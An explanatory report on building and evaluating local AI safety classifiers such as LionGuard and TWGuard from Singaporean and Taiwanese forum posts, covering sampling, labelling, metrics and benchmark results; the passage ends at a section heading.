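# Building AI safety datasets from scraped community forums: representativeness, consent and alternatives

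## What is a forum-derived safety dataset, and why build one?

A safety dataset is a collection of labelled texts that developers use to train or test an AI system's handling of harmful content. A forum-derived dataset consists of posts that people wrote for one another on a discussion forum, such as Reddit, Singapore's HardwareZone or Taiwan's PTT. Developers usually scrape these posts, which means they use a program to copy them in bulk. They use forums because these hold years of informal writing in the slang and mixed languages of a particular place, which general-purpose safety tools handle poorly.

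### What a safety classifier does

Most of these datasets are used for safety classifiers, models that score a text as safe or unsafe. Developers also call them guardrails or guard models, and *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a Singaporean classifier, uses "guardrail" and "moderation classifier" interchangeably. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the classifier checks the user's message before the chatbot receives it, and the system blocks the message or shows a warning if the score is too high. A classifier can also check the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. This was the main use Foo and Khoo (2024) intended in *LionGuard* for the classifier they built at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency.

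Nobody can write a rule that covers every wording of a threat or an insult, so developers train the classifier on labelled texts. The model produces a score for each text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference between the score and the label. After thousands of these adjustments, the model can score new texts to the extent that they resemble the labelled ones. The developer then sets a threshold, say 0.5, above which a text counts as unsafe. If a slur never appeared in training, the model has little basis for giving it a high score.

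### Local harm

Local harm is harmful speech whose meaning or seriousness depends on a place's language, groups, laws or history. Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, contains a lot of it. Speakers mix English with Malay, Tamil, Hokkien and other Chinese languages within a sentence (code-mixing), and they coin new words online.

Foo and Khoo discuss words such as "sinkie", a disparaging word Singaporeans use for themselves, and "ceca", a slur for Indian nationals. "Ceca" comes from the Comprehensive Economic Cooperation Agreement, a free-trade agreement between Singapore and India that has drawn criticism in Singapore. A model trained on ordinary English has seen "CECA" only as the name of a treaty, if at all, and has no basis for connecting it with contempt for a group. A list of banned words would not solve the problem, because it would also flag sober posts about trade policy.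 The classifier needs many examples of the word in use, labeled by someone who can tell when it is a slur.

The same paper lists six comments on which classifiers disagreed. Three widely used tools (OpenAI's Moderation API, Jigsaw's Perspective API and Meta's LlamaGuard) failed to mark as hateful a comment that used "ceca" as an insult, while LionGuard caught it. LionGuard missed a comment that called Malaysian permanent residents "leeches", an insult in plain English, which two of the general tools caught. Six hand-picked comments cannot show how often either failure happens, but they suggest that local training data complements general data rather than replacing it.

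Supporting a language does not guarantee support for every place where people speak it, either. Chu and colleagues point out that the Chinese word 媳婦 (xífù) commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. They add that the right label for a prompt about same-sex marriage may differ between Taiwan and Singapore, though people speak Mandarin in both.

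### Training, testing and monitoring

TWGuard is a recent example of forum text being used for training. Chu and colleagues at Chunghwa Telecom's laboratories started from two public collections: about 75,000 posts from the Gossiping board of PTT, one of Taiwan's largest bulletin boards, and about 25,000 conversations between Taiwanese users and an experimental chatbot. They kept only questions derived from the post titles and the users' prompts to the chatbot. They used automatic toxicity scores to narrow these to 2,009 forum items and 930 chatbot prompts, and at least two people labelled each one. The annotators found 621 unsafe items from the forum and 48 from the chatbot. More than 90% of the unsafe items therefore came from PTT, which largely explains why developers use forums.

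The team drew its safe examples from texts that scored low on Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, the kind of general tools that miss local slang. A slur that both tools missed could therefore have entered the training data labelled "safe".

Other developers use forum text to build a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing finished systems. For *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench around 1,341 Singlish texts. Of these, 553 are original community content from the web, 495 are forum comments that the team rewrote as chatbot requests using templates, and 293 are texts that language models generated to fool existing classifiers. The team tested 13 guardrails on the Singlish texts and their Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations, and found that performance fell significantly.

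Researchers can also read forum posts as reports of harm that happened to the writer. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 575,000 posts about harms from AI among 5.7 million Reddit posts, aiming to notice new kinds of harm early.

### How developers get the text

There are three routes to forum text, and they differ mainly in who controls the supply.

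- **Scraping pages.** A program requests the forum's web pages as a browser would, extracts the posts from the page code and follows the links to the next page. This works as long as the site shows its pages to visitors and does not block the program. Foo and Khoo used publicly available HardwareZone comments. Rowe and colleagues drew on an existing crawl of public Reddit pages that respects robots.txt, the file in which a site tells crawlers where they may go.
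- **An official API.** An application programming interface is a channel through which a site supplies data to other people's programs. NetLab UFRJ's *19 Reddit*, an assessment of Reddit's API, sets out the steps: the researcher applies for a developer or research account and, once approved, sends credentials with each request and gets back structured data. The site decides who may connect and can withdraw access.
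- **A third-party archive.** Somebody else has already collected the posts and offers copies. Pushshift gathered Reddit posts through the official API and by 2019 held 651 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments. LionGuard's Reddit comments came from there. Arctic Shift is a newer archive, which Heitmann, in *arctic shift*, offers as bulk downloads, a limited API and a web interface, with a form for people who want their data removed. An archive can keep a post after its writer has deleted it from the forum.

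Reddit is restricting the first two routes. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new requests for public API access on 31 October 2026. On 12 January 2027, Reddit will start cutting off unregistered apps, and in March it will end the remaining public access, except for partners with written agreements. It also set 13 November 2026 as the end date for its RSS feeds, which let programs check for new posts without logging in. In an announcement quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026), Reddit's administrators blamed "large-scale scraping and automated abuse".

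Page scraping will get harder too. In late October, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site will become mainly logged-in. Nearly 59% of its daily users were logged out in the third quarter of 2026, and tests of the change will begin in selected markets outside the United States (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*). The homepage will stay open to everyone (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). Archives that collect new posts through the public API will lose access like everyone else, so a team that wants fresh Reddit text in 2027 will probably need an agreement with the company.

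### Precision, recall, F1 and PR-AUC

Four measures recur in work on classifiers, and a small real test is enough to define three of them. Rowe and colleagues checked their filter by hand on 100 posts, 50 that it had flagged as describing an AI harm and 50 that it had not. Their published scores correspond to these counts:

| | Describes an AI harm | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flagged it | 35 | 15 |
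| Filter did not flag it | 1 | 49 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 35 of 50, or 0.70. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flagged, here 35 of 36, or 0.97. A safety classifier with low precision blocks harmless speech, and one with low recall lets harmful texts through. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is 0.81 here, closer to the lower of the two. Some papers also give the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, which is 15 of 64 in this test.

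The test's recall figure may not hold for the full collection, because half the test posts were flagged, whereas the filter flagged only about one in ten posts overall. One of the 50 unflagged test posts was a miss, or 2%. The same rate among the roughly 5.1 million unflagged posts in the full collection would mean about 100,000 misses, against some 400,000 correct finds. Recall for the full collection would then be nearer 0.8, though a single missed post is weak evidence for any estimate.

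Accuracy, the share of all texts that a classifier labels correctly, is of little use when harm is rare. About 6% of LionGuard's labelled texts were unsafe, so a program that labelled every text safe would be right about 94% of the time and catch nothing. With the threshold at 0.5, Foo and Khoo report precision of 0.63 and recall of 0.81 for LionGuard, against 0.74 and 0.56 for OpenAI's Moderation API. These figures give F1 scores of about 0.71 and 0.64. LionGuard catches more of the unsafe texts, but a larger share of the texts it flags are safe. Which classifier is better depends on what the operator does with a flagged text.

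A different threshold would give different precision and recall. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold, because the curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that scores texts at random gets roughly the proportion of unsafe texts in the test data. Foo and Khoo chose PR-AUC because unsafe texts were so scarce in their data. LionGuard reached 0.819 and the Moderation API 0.675, measured against labels assigned by language models.

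Chu and colleagues report that TWGuard's F1 score is 0.289 higher than that of Llama Guard 3, the model they started from, and that its false positive rate is 94.9% lower than the strongest competitor's.

### Population, sampling frame and sample

Each of these scores measures performance on a particular set of texts, and how well it generalizes depends on how that set was sampled. Statisticians distinguish between the population, which is everything one wants to know about, the sampling frame, which is the set of texts from which a sample could be drawn, and the sample, which is the set actually drawn. For LionGuard, the population might be all the harmful speech that people in Singapore write or see online. The frame was about 8.9 million comments from one HardwareZone board and three Reddit communities between 2020 and 2023, and the sample was 138,000 of those comments.

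A developer who selects too many angry threads can correct for it because the developer knows the selection method. The same correction doesn't work for people who never post on the forum, because they have no chance of entering the sample. Collecting more comments from the same boards would not add them. Rowe and colleagues say that posts in online communities do not represent offline populations.

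The right population also depends on what the dataset is for. A chatbot guardrail has to classify what people type to chatbots, which can differ considerably from what they post on forums. In the TWGuard data, after the same automatic screening, people judged about 5% of the chatbot prompts unsafe, compared with about 39% of the forum items that received a definite label. Chua and colleagues rewrote forum comments as requests partly to make them more like chatbot prompts, though nobody actually typed the rewritten versions to a chatbot.

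The mix of safe and unsafe texts also affects a classifier's scores. In RabakBench, 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. With that mix, a classifier that catches 80% of unsafe texts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would be correct in about 98% of its flags. If only 6% of the texts were unsafe, which is close to LionGuard's proportion, about half of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the test texts were drawn from.

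A high score on forum text therefore does not show whom the posts represent or which harms they contain. It also does not show what right a developer has to use posts that people wrote for one another for this purpose.

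## How is a forum turned into a safety dataset?

Harmful posts are rare even on forums with a bad reputation, so a developer who labels posts at random pays mostly for harmless ones. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled at random in *HateDay* to measure hate speech properly. They drew 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, in twelve sets of 20,000, one for each of eight languages and four countries. Three people labelled each tweet. On average 0.7% were hateful, or about 1,700 tweets from 720,000 judgements. In the Kenyan set the rate was 0.2%, or about 40 tweets, too few to train a classifier on.

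Most developers therefore use enrichment, which means oversampling texts that are likely to be unsafe. They may search for keywords or topics, as LionGuard did in Singapore, or rank texts by an existing classifier's score, as TWGuard did in Taiwan. Enrichment makes a dataset affordable, but the choice of keywords or classifier largely determines which harms the dataset will contain.

### LionGuard, step by step

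Foo and Khoo began with every thread from 2020 to 2023 on HardwareZone's Eat-Drink-Man-Woman board and in three Reddit communities, r/Singapore, r/SingaporeHappenings and r/SingaporeRaw. The team inspected the 8.9 million comments by hand and found that only a small minority were unsafe, even though the HardwareZone board is notorious in Singapore for misogynistic and xenophobic comments. The share was small partly because moderators had already removed many of the worst comments.

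The team then wrote a list of about 90 words and phrases and pulled out whole threads that discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words. The list mixes several kinds of term:

- slurs, such as "ceca" and "tiong" (for people from China)
- sexual slang and Hokkien swear words
- public controversies, such as "377a", Singapore's former law against sex between men
- ordinary words, among them "indian", "filipino", "foreign", "curry" and "kick"

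This flagged about 400,000 comments, or 4.5% of the collection. The team drew 69,000 of them at random and added another 69,000 from the roughly 8.5 million unflagged comments.

Taking whole threads makes the sample less dependent on keywords. If one person writes "ceca" and the next replies with an insult that nobody on the team has heard of, both comments can enter the sample. But Foo and Khoo do not explain how a thread qualified. The list includes "siao", an everyday Singlish word for "crazy". Threads in which anybody used that word, or "foreign", or "drug", would probably make up far more than 4.5% of two large Singaporean forums. The team may have matched only thread titles. Whether they matched titles or comments affects how well the classifier handles harmless uses of these words.

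The team defined seven categories of harm by combining those of OpenAI, Jigsaw and Meta with Singapore's codes of practice for internet content. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2 then labelled the comments. Each model received a glossary of 15 slang terms and seven example comments, and had to answer yes or no for every category and give a reason. The team instructed the models to lean towards "unsafe" and mark anything with a 50% chance of being toxic. The prompt also set a broad standard for harm, listing as "violent" an example comment that recounts a man's knife attack on his wife as a news event.

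Twelve of the 15 glossary terms also appear on the keyword list. The team's knowledge of slang therefore shaped both which threads entered the dataset and how the models labelled them.

Before the full run, the team tested the models on 200 difficult comments that its members had labelled, 143 of them as unsafe. It dropped a fourth candidate, Llama 2, which labelled nearly every comment unsafe. Llama 2's precision was 0.73, hardly better than the 0.715 that flagging all 200 would give. It also misinterpreted a mention of po chai pills, a herbal stomach remedy, as a reference to sexual enhancement drugs.

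### What unanimity keeps and drops

The binary classifier, which labels text only as safe or unsafe, was trained on comments on which all three models agreed. These made up 99,597 texts, or 72.2% of the sample, and the other 38,403 were discarded. The models agreed on more than 96% of texts for six of the seven categories, but on only 72.4% for "toxic", which covers rudeness, profanity and slurs. Most of the discarded comments are therefore probably ones where the models disagreed about whether something was rude enough to count as toxic. They likely include sarcasm, banter between friends and insults that people use about themselves.

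Foo and Khoo chose unanimity because it gave more accurate labels than a majority vote on their 200 test comments. *LionGuard 2* compared the two rules again with newer models. Discarding texts without a unanimous label still produced a better classifier than majority voting, even when texts with split votes were given less weight. This is good evidence for leaving ambiguous texts out of training. However, the classifier still has to score such texts when users write them, and a test set that also leaves them out cannot measure how well it does.

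Models can also agree on a wrong label. If a slur was absent from the training data of all three models, they may all label a comment containing it as safe, and that error then enters the new dataset. Human checks can catch some of these errors. Foo and Khoo paid crowdworkers to label part of the data for comparison, and *LionGuard 2* compared six models with six human annotators and kept the three that best matched the annotators.

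The published counts show how little of each harm the process found:

| Category | Positive texts | Percentage in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (any category) | 8,375 | 6.15% |
| Toxic | 7,295 | 7.30% |
| Sexual | 695 | 0.51% |
| Hateful | 537 | 0.40% |
| Violent | 153 | 0.11% |
| Encouraging public harm | 147 | 0.11% |
| Harassment | 101 | 0.07% |
| Encouraging self-harm | 82 | 0.06% |

A text can belong to several categories, so the seven counts add up to more than 8,375. The percentages have different denominators, which is why "toxic" appears more common than "unsafe", even though unsafe texts include the toxic ones. The unsafe count is 6.15% of about 136,200 texts, slightly fewer than the full 138,000. The toxic count is 7.30% of about 99,900, the number of texts on which the models agreed about toxicity. The labelling rule implies that the 8,375 unsafe texts are all among the 99,597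 unanimous ones. If so, 8.4% of the binary classifier's data was unsafe.

"Toxic" texts make up 87% of the unsafe total. Only 537 comments are labelled "hateful", although xenophobia was a main reason to build a local classifier and many of the keywords name ethnic or national groups. Only 82 are labelled as self-harm. The team set aside 15% of the data for testing, so the classifier's self-harm score is probably based on about a dozen comments. For the second version, the team added 924 posts from a collection covering r/SuicideWatch, r/depression and r/teenagers, which are not Singaporean communities.

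### From the sample back to the forum

The 6% is mostly a product of the sampling, so it shouldn't be read as the share of unsafe comments on Singaporean forums. A comment in a flagged thread had about a 17% chance of selection (69,000 ÷ 400,000), compared with about 0.8% for any other comment (69,000 ÷ 8,500,000), which made it about 21 times as likely to enter the dataset.

The published counts do not separate the two halves of the sample, so the forum's true rate is unknown. An example with assumed rates shows how far it could be from 6%. Suppose that 11% of comments in flagged threads are unsafe, and 1% of all others:

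| | Comments on the forums | Unsafe | Comments in the sample | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged threads | 400,000 | 44,000 | 69,000 | 7,590 |
| Other threads | 8,500,000 | 85,000 | 69,000 | 690 |
| Total | 8,900,000 | 129,000 (about 1.5%) | 138,000 | 8,280 (6.0%) |

The sample total is close to the real 8,375, yet only about 1.5% of the forums' comments are unsafe. In this example, the unflagged threads hold about two-thirds of all unsafe comments on the forums but supply only 8% of those in the dataset. The classifier would therefore be trained mainly on arguments about controversies the team already had in mind, with few examples of the abuse that turns up in threads about food or phones.

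The dataset would also be 6% unsafe if 9% of its comments from flagged threads and 3% of the others were unsafe, and 3.3% of the forums' comments would then be unsafe. With rates of 12% and zero, the figure for the forums would be 0.5%. Anyone with separate counts of unsafe comments in the two halves could estimate the forums' rate by weighting them. Each sampled comment from a flagged thread stands for about 6 comments on the forums, and each of the others for about 123. The estimate would still be uncertain, because a single wrong label in the second group would add or remove about 123 unsafe comments.

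The difference matters to anyone who runs the classifier on a whole forum. LionGuard's precision of 0.63 comes from the enriched data. If its false positive rate stayed the same and only 1.5% of comments were unsafe, about one in five flagged comments would actually be unsafe. The real precision might be higher, since quiet threads probably produce fewer false positives than angry ones.

### When the screening tool also decides what is safe

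Chu and colleagues took the PTT posts for TWGuard from a corpus that another developer had published in 2019, and did no scraping themselves. They used scores from Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, rather than writing a keyword list, to choose the 2,009 PTT items and 930 chatbot prompts that people labelled.

The annotators had to separate prompts that a system should block from sensitive ones that a chatbot could answer with care. They settled disagreements by discussion, and judged 968 of the PTT items safe and 621 unsafe. The team excluded the other 420, about a fifth, because the annotators were unsure or the text fell outside the criteria, which removes hard cases, as LionGuard's unanimity rule does.

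The finished dataset has 18,134 texts, of which 1,302 are unsafe. People found 669 of the unsafe texts in the two collections, and a language model generated the other 633, which people checked. The remaining 16,832 texts are safe examples, which the team drew from texts with low toxicity scores. Even if these include all 1,850 texts that the annotators judged safe, almost 15,000 have no human label.

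When both tools miss a post containing a local slur, the post never reaches an annotator, even though a local dataset is supposed to cover such words. If the post enters the dataset as a safe example, training lowers the classifier's score for that slur. If 1% of the safe examples were mislabelled this way, that would be about 168 posts, or one for every four unsafe texts that people found.

The test would not reveal the labelling error, because Chu and colleagues tested TWGuard on 665 texts held back from the same pool, 133 of them unsafe. If a slur is labelled "safe" in the test set, a competing classifier that flags it is given a false positive, and TWGuard is scored as correct for letting it through.

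Some evidence suggests that the damage is limited. Qwen3Guard, a Chinese guard model, flagged 21 test texts that were labeled safe. The team read them and found that 18 concerned politics. One asked a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. These look like false alarms rather than mislabeled slurs. But Qwen3Guard has no special training in Taiwanese slang either, so it would probably miss many of the same words as the screening tools.

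The team could check this directly, with little work, by having people label a random sample of the low-scoring texts before using the rest. If they read 500 and found nothing unsafe, the team could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.6%. LionGuard's design is safer on this point because the language models also labelled the 69,000 comments from unflagged threads, so comments outside the keyword search were not assumed to be safe.

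Choosing safe examples by low score also makes the test easier. The tools flagged 968 PTT items that people judged harmless, and these are the safe texts most likely to fool a classifier. The team's description suggests that the test contains few of them. If so, TWGuard mostly had to distinguish alarming texts from bland ones. It made one false alarm on the 532 safe test texts.

The 7.18% unsafe rate in Chu and colleagues' dataset does not measure the rate in either of their sources, although they describe it as a natural, real-world distribution comparable to that of ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The texts their annotators found unsafe make up 0.8% of all PTT posts and 0.2% of all distinct chatbot prompts. Both figures are minimums, because people read only the texts that the tools selected.

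Developers can adjust the mix of safe and unsafe texts. When the team trained TWGuard on equal numbers of each, the model caught about three more of the 133 unsafe test texts and raised about four more false alarms. The *LionGuard 2* team also increased the share of unsafe texts, randomly removing safe ones until 13% of the data was unsafe, because this improved recall.

### What keyword sampling teaches a classifier

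Enrichment can also teach a classifier to associate harmless words with abuse. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examines a widely used Twitter dataset from 2016, built by searching for 17 terms likely to appear alongside abuse. The search brought in many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so "football" and "sport" appeared almost exclusively in abusive examples.

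Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets containing one of those two words. It labeled 70% of them abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. They then removed 25 words unrelated to abuse, such as "announcer", and the classifier's F1 on the original dataset fell from 0.80 to 0.75, because part of its measured performance had come from words associated with the search topics.

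The same dataset had a second flaw that forum data can easily have too. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise three people's writing. A classifier trained on this dataset reached F1 scores of only 0.53 to 0.62 when tested on five others. LionGuard's developers kept all comments from a thread in either the training data or the test data, so that the test would not contain replies from conversations seen in training. A prolific poster could still appear in both through different threads.

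In LionGuard's case, the words "indian", "filipino" and "foreign" could cause this problem. If the team flagged every thread in which they occurred, the 69,000 comments from other threads contain none of them. All the harmless uses in the training data would then come from threads the team had picked as likely to be unsafe, and the classifier might treat "indian" as a warning sign. It would be easy to repeat the football experiment by running LionGuard on a few hundred random comments that mention Indian food or foreign travel and counting how many it flags. As a remedy, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen texts that contain the suspect words. Most of these texts are harmless, so the words lose their false association with abuse. To prevent the second flaw, they suggest limiting the number of posts per author.

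The effect of a keyword search depends on the kind of keyword. For example, a search for swear words mostly finds swearing. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three datasets and found that the more a dataset depended on keywords, the smaller its "abuse" class was relative to its "offensive" class. LionGuard's large "toxic" category and small "hateful" one fit this pattern, although the broad definition of "toxic" would have made that category large anyway.

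Searching by topic seems to have the opposite effect. In the three datasets that Wiegand and colleagues classed as topic-driven, between 33% and 51% of abusive posts contained a recognised abusive word. In three datasets closer to random samples, the range was 65% to 77%. Topic searches thus bring in more abuse by stereotype and insinuation, which is harder to detect. But the datasets came from different websites, which may explain some of the difference. LionGuard's list combines both kinds of search, and the published counts don't show which posts each kind found.

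More recent work shows how much enriched datasets can inflate a classifier's measured performance. Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available hate speech detectors on three kinds of text and measured average precision, another name for PR-AUC. The detectors averaged 87.2% on short sentences written as test cases, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on random tweets.

Some of that fall occurs because average precision drops when harm is rarer, and a program that guessed at random would score about 0.7% on these tweets. But the detectors were also poor in absolute terms. The best one did not achieve both precision and recall above 50% for any language or country. On average, nearly a third of the 50 tweets it ranked as most hateful in each set were offensive but not hateful, and others quoted somebody else's hateful remark. Such texts are common on ordinary social media, and a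 classifier needs enough of them in its training data to learn to distinguish them from hate speech.

### Finding harm without a word list

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) finds rare texts another way, by adapting pooling, a method from search engine evaluation. Several systems each rank the collection, and people label the texts at the top of every list. A post that one system ranks low can still be selected if another ranks it high, and nobody needs to think of the right keyword, but the dataset will still miss a slur that none of the systems recognises.

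Another approach is to search the posts that an existing filter has passed. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, did this with posts from the social network Bluesky, many of which included images. Their annotators judged 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 posts unsafe. The team then selected 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had not labelled but that were closest in meaning to posts it had labelled. The annotators judged 34.6% of these unsafe.

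The team chose the posts most likely to be misses, so that figure is not Bluesky's overall miss rate. But the method was about 13 times as productive as random sampling for finding training examples, and the existing filter had missed every unsafe post it found. TWGuard's developers could apply the method by searching their low-scoring texts for those that most resemble the 621 unsafe PTT items and having people label the matches. This would catch a new slur in a familiar kind of insult, but it would be less likely to find a harm unlike anything in the collection. To find such harms, the developers would still need people to read some posts chosen at random.

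## What does forum text capture that other data misses?

Forum text contains local slang, code-mixing and habits of speech that general safety datasets mostly lack. Classifiers trained on it detect far more of the harm on local forums than general tools do. Their advantage is smaller, and sometimes disappears, on tests built from other kinds of text. Forum posts can also reveal harms that experts have left off their lists.

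### Gains from local training data

On Foo and Khoo's test comments, LionGuard had a PR-AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's Moderation API, 0.588 for Perspective and 0.459 for LlamaGuard. OpenAI's tool had higher precision than LionGuard but lower recall. LionGuard led the best general tool by 0.480 to 0.228 on hateful comments, but by only 0.507 to 0.488 on self-harm.

*LionGuard 2*, the second version of the classifier, tests the data more directly by training the same classifier design on different texts. The average F1 was 0.803 with only comments from Singaporean forums, 0.453 with only public English safety datasets, and 0.815 with both. Adding the English data to the forum comments therefore improved the result very little.

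The paper does not give the sizes of these training sets or name the tests behind the averages. The final dataset has 20,333 forum comments and 3,776 English texts, so the forum version may have had over five times as many training examples. Quantity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the team had plenty more English data available. It tried three other public datasets and dropped them because they made the results worse. Some excluded datasets lowered F1 by as much as 30%.

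Local data also needs a strong general model. Both versions of LionGuard use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Other companies and laboratories train these models on huge general text collections, and the LionGuard developers train only a small classifier that takes the numbers as input. For the second version, they tried six embedding models with the same classifier design. On the Singlish texts in RabakBench, the F1 score was 0.881 with OpenAI's model and between 0.446 and 0.642 with the other five. The choice of embedding model mattered about as much as the choice between local and English data.

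One of the five, BGE-M3, scored 0.519, while the first LionGuard, which used an older model from the same family, scored 0.584 on the same texts. Much of the second version's improvement therefore seems to come from the embedding model rather than the new training data.

Unlabelled forum text helped much less than labelled text. Foo and Khoo further trained their embedding models on 500,000 unlabelled comments from the same forums, with negligible effect. Their classifier built on SingBERT, an embedding model specialised in Singlish, reached a PR-AUC of only 0.194.

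In Taiwan, Chu and colleagues greatly improved an existing guard model, Llama Guard 3, by training it on their local dataset. Of the 133 unsafe texts in their test, the original model caught 75 and the retrained model, TWGuard, caught 125. False alarms fell from 14 to 1, and F1 rose from 0.676 to 0.965. A version trained on only 1,078 texts, none of them machine-generated, reached an F1 of 0.956. In a pilot, the Singaporean team trained the same Llama Guard model on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, which raised its F1 on RabakBench's Singlish texts from 0.552 to 0.898.

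### Conventions as well as vocabulary

Chu and colleagues also examined the 58 unsafe texts that Llama Guard 3 had missed. About 40 (69%) were gossip-style questions (問卦, wèn guà), in which Taiwanese internet users phrase an opinion or insult as an idle question. One asks how many more years it will take for gay people to die out, now that they can marry. It contains no slur or threat, so a model that interprets it literally will detect only a request for information.

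Other misses involved Taiwanese Hokkien. In one, the writer spelled a Hokkien word for sex with Chinese characters chosen for their sound, so the usual Mandarin word did not appear. A list of slurs would not catch the gossip-style question, and a developer inventing examples might not think of that question or the Hokkien spelling.

However, gossip-style questions are common as post titles on PTT's Gossiping board, which supplied nearly half of the dataset's unsafe texts. If the test has the same mix of sources as the whole dataset, about 63 of its 133 unsafe texts are PTT titles, and these probably include most of the 40 questions. TWGuard has learned a convention of that board, and how often people use it with a chatbot is unknown.

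### When the test resembles the training data

LionGuard's test comments came from the same forums as its training comments, and the same three language models labelled both. A high score therefore partly measures how well the classifier has learned the patterns in those forums and in those models' labels.

The results for violence show how much the labellers' definitions can matter. Violent comments need not contain local slang, yet LionGuard's PR-AUC was 0.514, against 0.137 for the Moderation API, 0.073 for Perspective and 0.005 for LlamaGuard. LionGuard's category includes any text that depicts death or injury, but Foo and Khoo matched it with Perspective's score for threats. A comment describing a stabbing in the news is violent under LionGuard's definition but is not a threat, so Perspective can correctly give it a low threat score and have its PR-AUC reduced as a result.

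The labels agree with human judgement in clear cases. Three crowdworkers labelled each of 11,997 comments. On 3,332 of these, the three workers all agreed with one another, as did the three models, and the workers' label matched the models' label 94.1% of the time. That figure excludes the other 72% of the comments, where the workers, the models or both disagreed among themselves.

TWGuard's test has the same weakness, because its texts came from the same pool as the training data. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to test TWGuard on a separate Taiwanese dataset.

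### Results on other tests

The LionGuard 2 team ran both versions on several public benchmarks. One of them, *SGHateCheck* (2024), includes 28 functional tests for Singlish. Each test is a group of short cases that checks one skill, such as recognising a threat or not flagging someone who quotes hate speech to condemn it. *SGHateCheck* adapts an existing English test suite with help from experts on Singaporean society. The other benchmarks include SGToxicGuard, which is also Singaporean, the general English benchmarks BeaverTails and SimpleSafetyTests, and a moderation test set from OpenAI. The table gives F1 scores from *LionGuard 2*.

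| Test | LionGuard 2 | First LionGuard | OpenAI Moderation | Best general tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own test set | 0.770 | 0.537 | 0.547 | 0.571 |
| RabakBench, Singlish | 0.881 | 0.584 | 0.640 | 0.696 |
| *SGHateCheck*, Singlish | 0.988 | 0.455 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| SGToxicGuard, Singlish | 0.997 | 0.242 | 0.773 | 0.947 |
| BeaverTails | 0.737 | 0.350 | 0.654 | 0.764 |
| OpenAI's test set | 0.705 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.822 |
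| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.000 | 0.347 | 0.810 | 0.980 |

The first LionGuard scores below OpenAI's tool on all seven tests, although it beat that tool in its original evaluation. OpenAI upgraded its moderation model in 2024, which probably explains some of the reversal. But LionGuard's score also fell, from an F1 of about 0.71 on the original test to 0.537 on the new team test, which draws on the same collection of forum comments. Both the labels and the style had changed. Newer models had assigned the labels under revised categories, and a language model had rewritten more than half of the test texts as chatbot requests.

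The same-source objection doesn't apply to LionGuard 2's result on *SGHateCheck*, because the benchmark's texts don't come from forums, though the two papers share an author. LionGuard 2 leads the best general tool by 0.092 there, compared with 0.185 on RabakBench, which consists partly of forum text. The lead is smaller partly because the best general tool already scores 0.896 on SGHateCheck, which leaves little room for improvement. The best general tools outperform LionGuard 2 on BeaverTails and OpenAI's test set. Its perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests should be interpreted carefully, because that benchmark contains only unsafe prompts and a program that flagged everything would also score 1.

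The developers also had native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil write 391 test cases by hand, including harmless requests that contain alarming words. LionGuard 2 classified 132 of the 166 Malay cases correctly, compared with 117 for Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. In Chinese it got 100 of 117 right, compared with Azure's 95. In Tamil it got only 44 of 108 right, compared with Azure's 72, which left Azure slightly ahead overall. The Malay result is impressive because the training data contained Malay only as words mixed into Singlish, though the multilingual embedding model must explain part of it.

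Researchers outside the LionGuard team found a smaller advantage. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested 20 safety classifiers and general models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. On prompts, LionGuard 2 had an average PR-AUC of 0.702, compared with 0.723 for OpenAI's tool and 0.802 for Llama Guard 3. This average is unfair to LionGuard 2 because its developers did not design it for Burmese, Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai or Vietnamese.

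The English results are a better comparison. On prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics, LionGuard 2 scored 0.958, OpenAI's tool 0.953 and Llama Guard 3 0.973. The benchmark's Singaporean prompts are in Tamil and English, not Singlish, so it does not test LionGuard 2's main strength. But the scores suggest that training on forum slang brings little benefit when people write about local matters in ordinary English.

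A harder part of the benchmark consists of requests for content that breaks local taboos. LionGuard 2 scored 0.467 on the English version. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.583 to 0.612 for three classifiers trained on synthetic text about Southeast Asian cultures. Across all the cultural prompts, these classifiers averaged 0.794 to 0.800, compared with 0.657 for LionGuard 2. The same researchers built the benchmark and the winning classifiers, so this comparison may also favour their classifiers.

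### Forum posts and chatbot prompts

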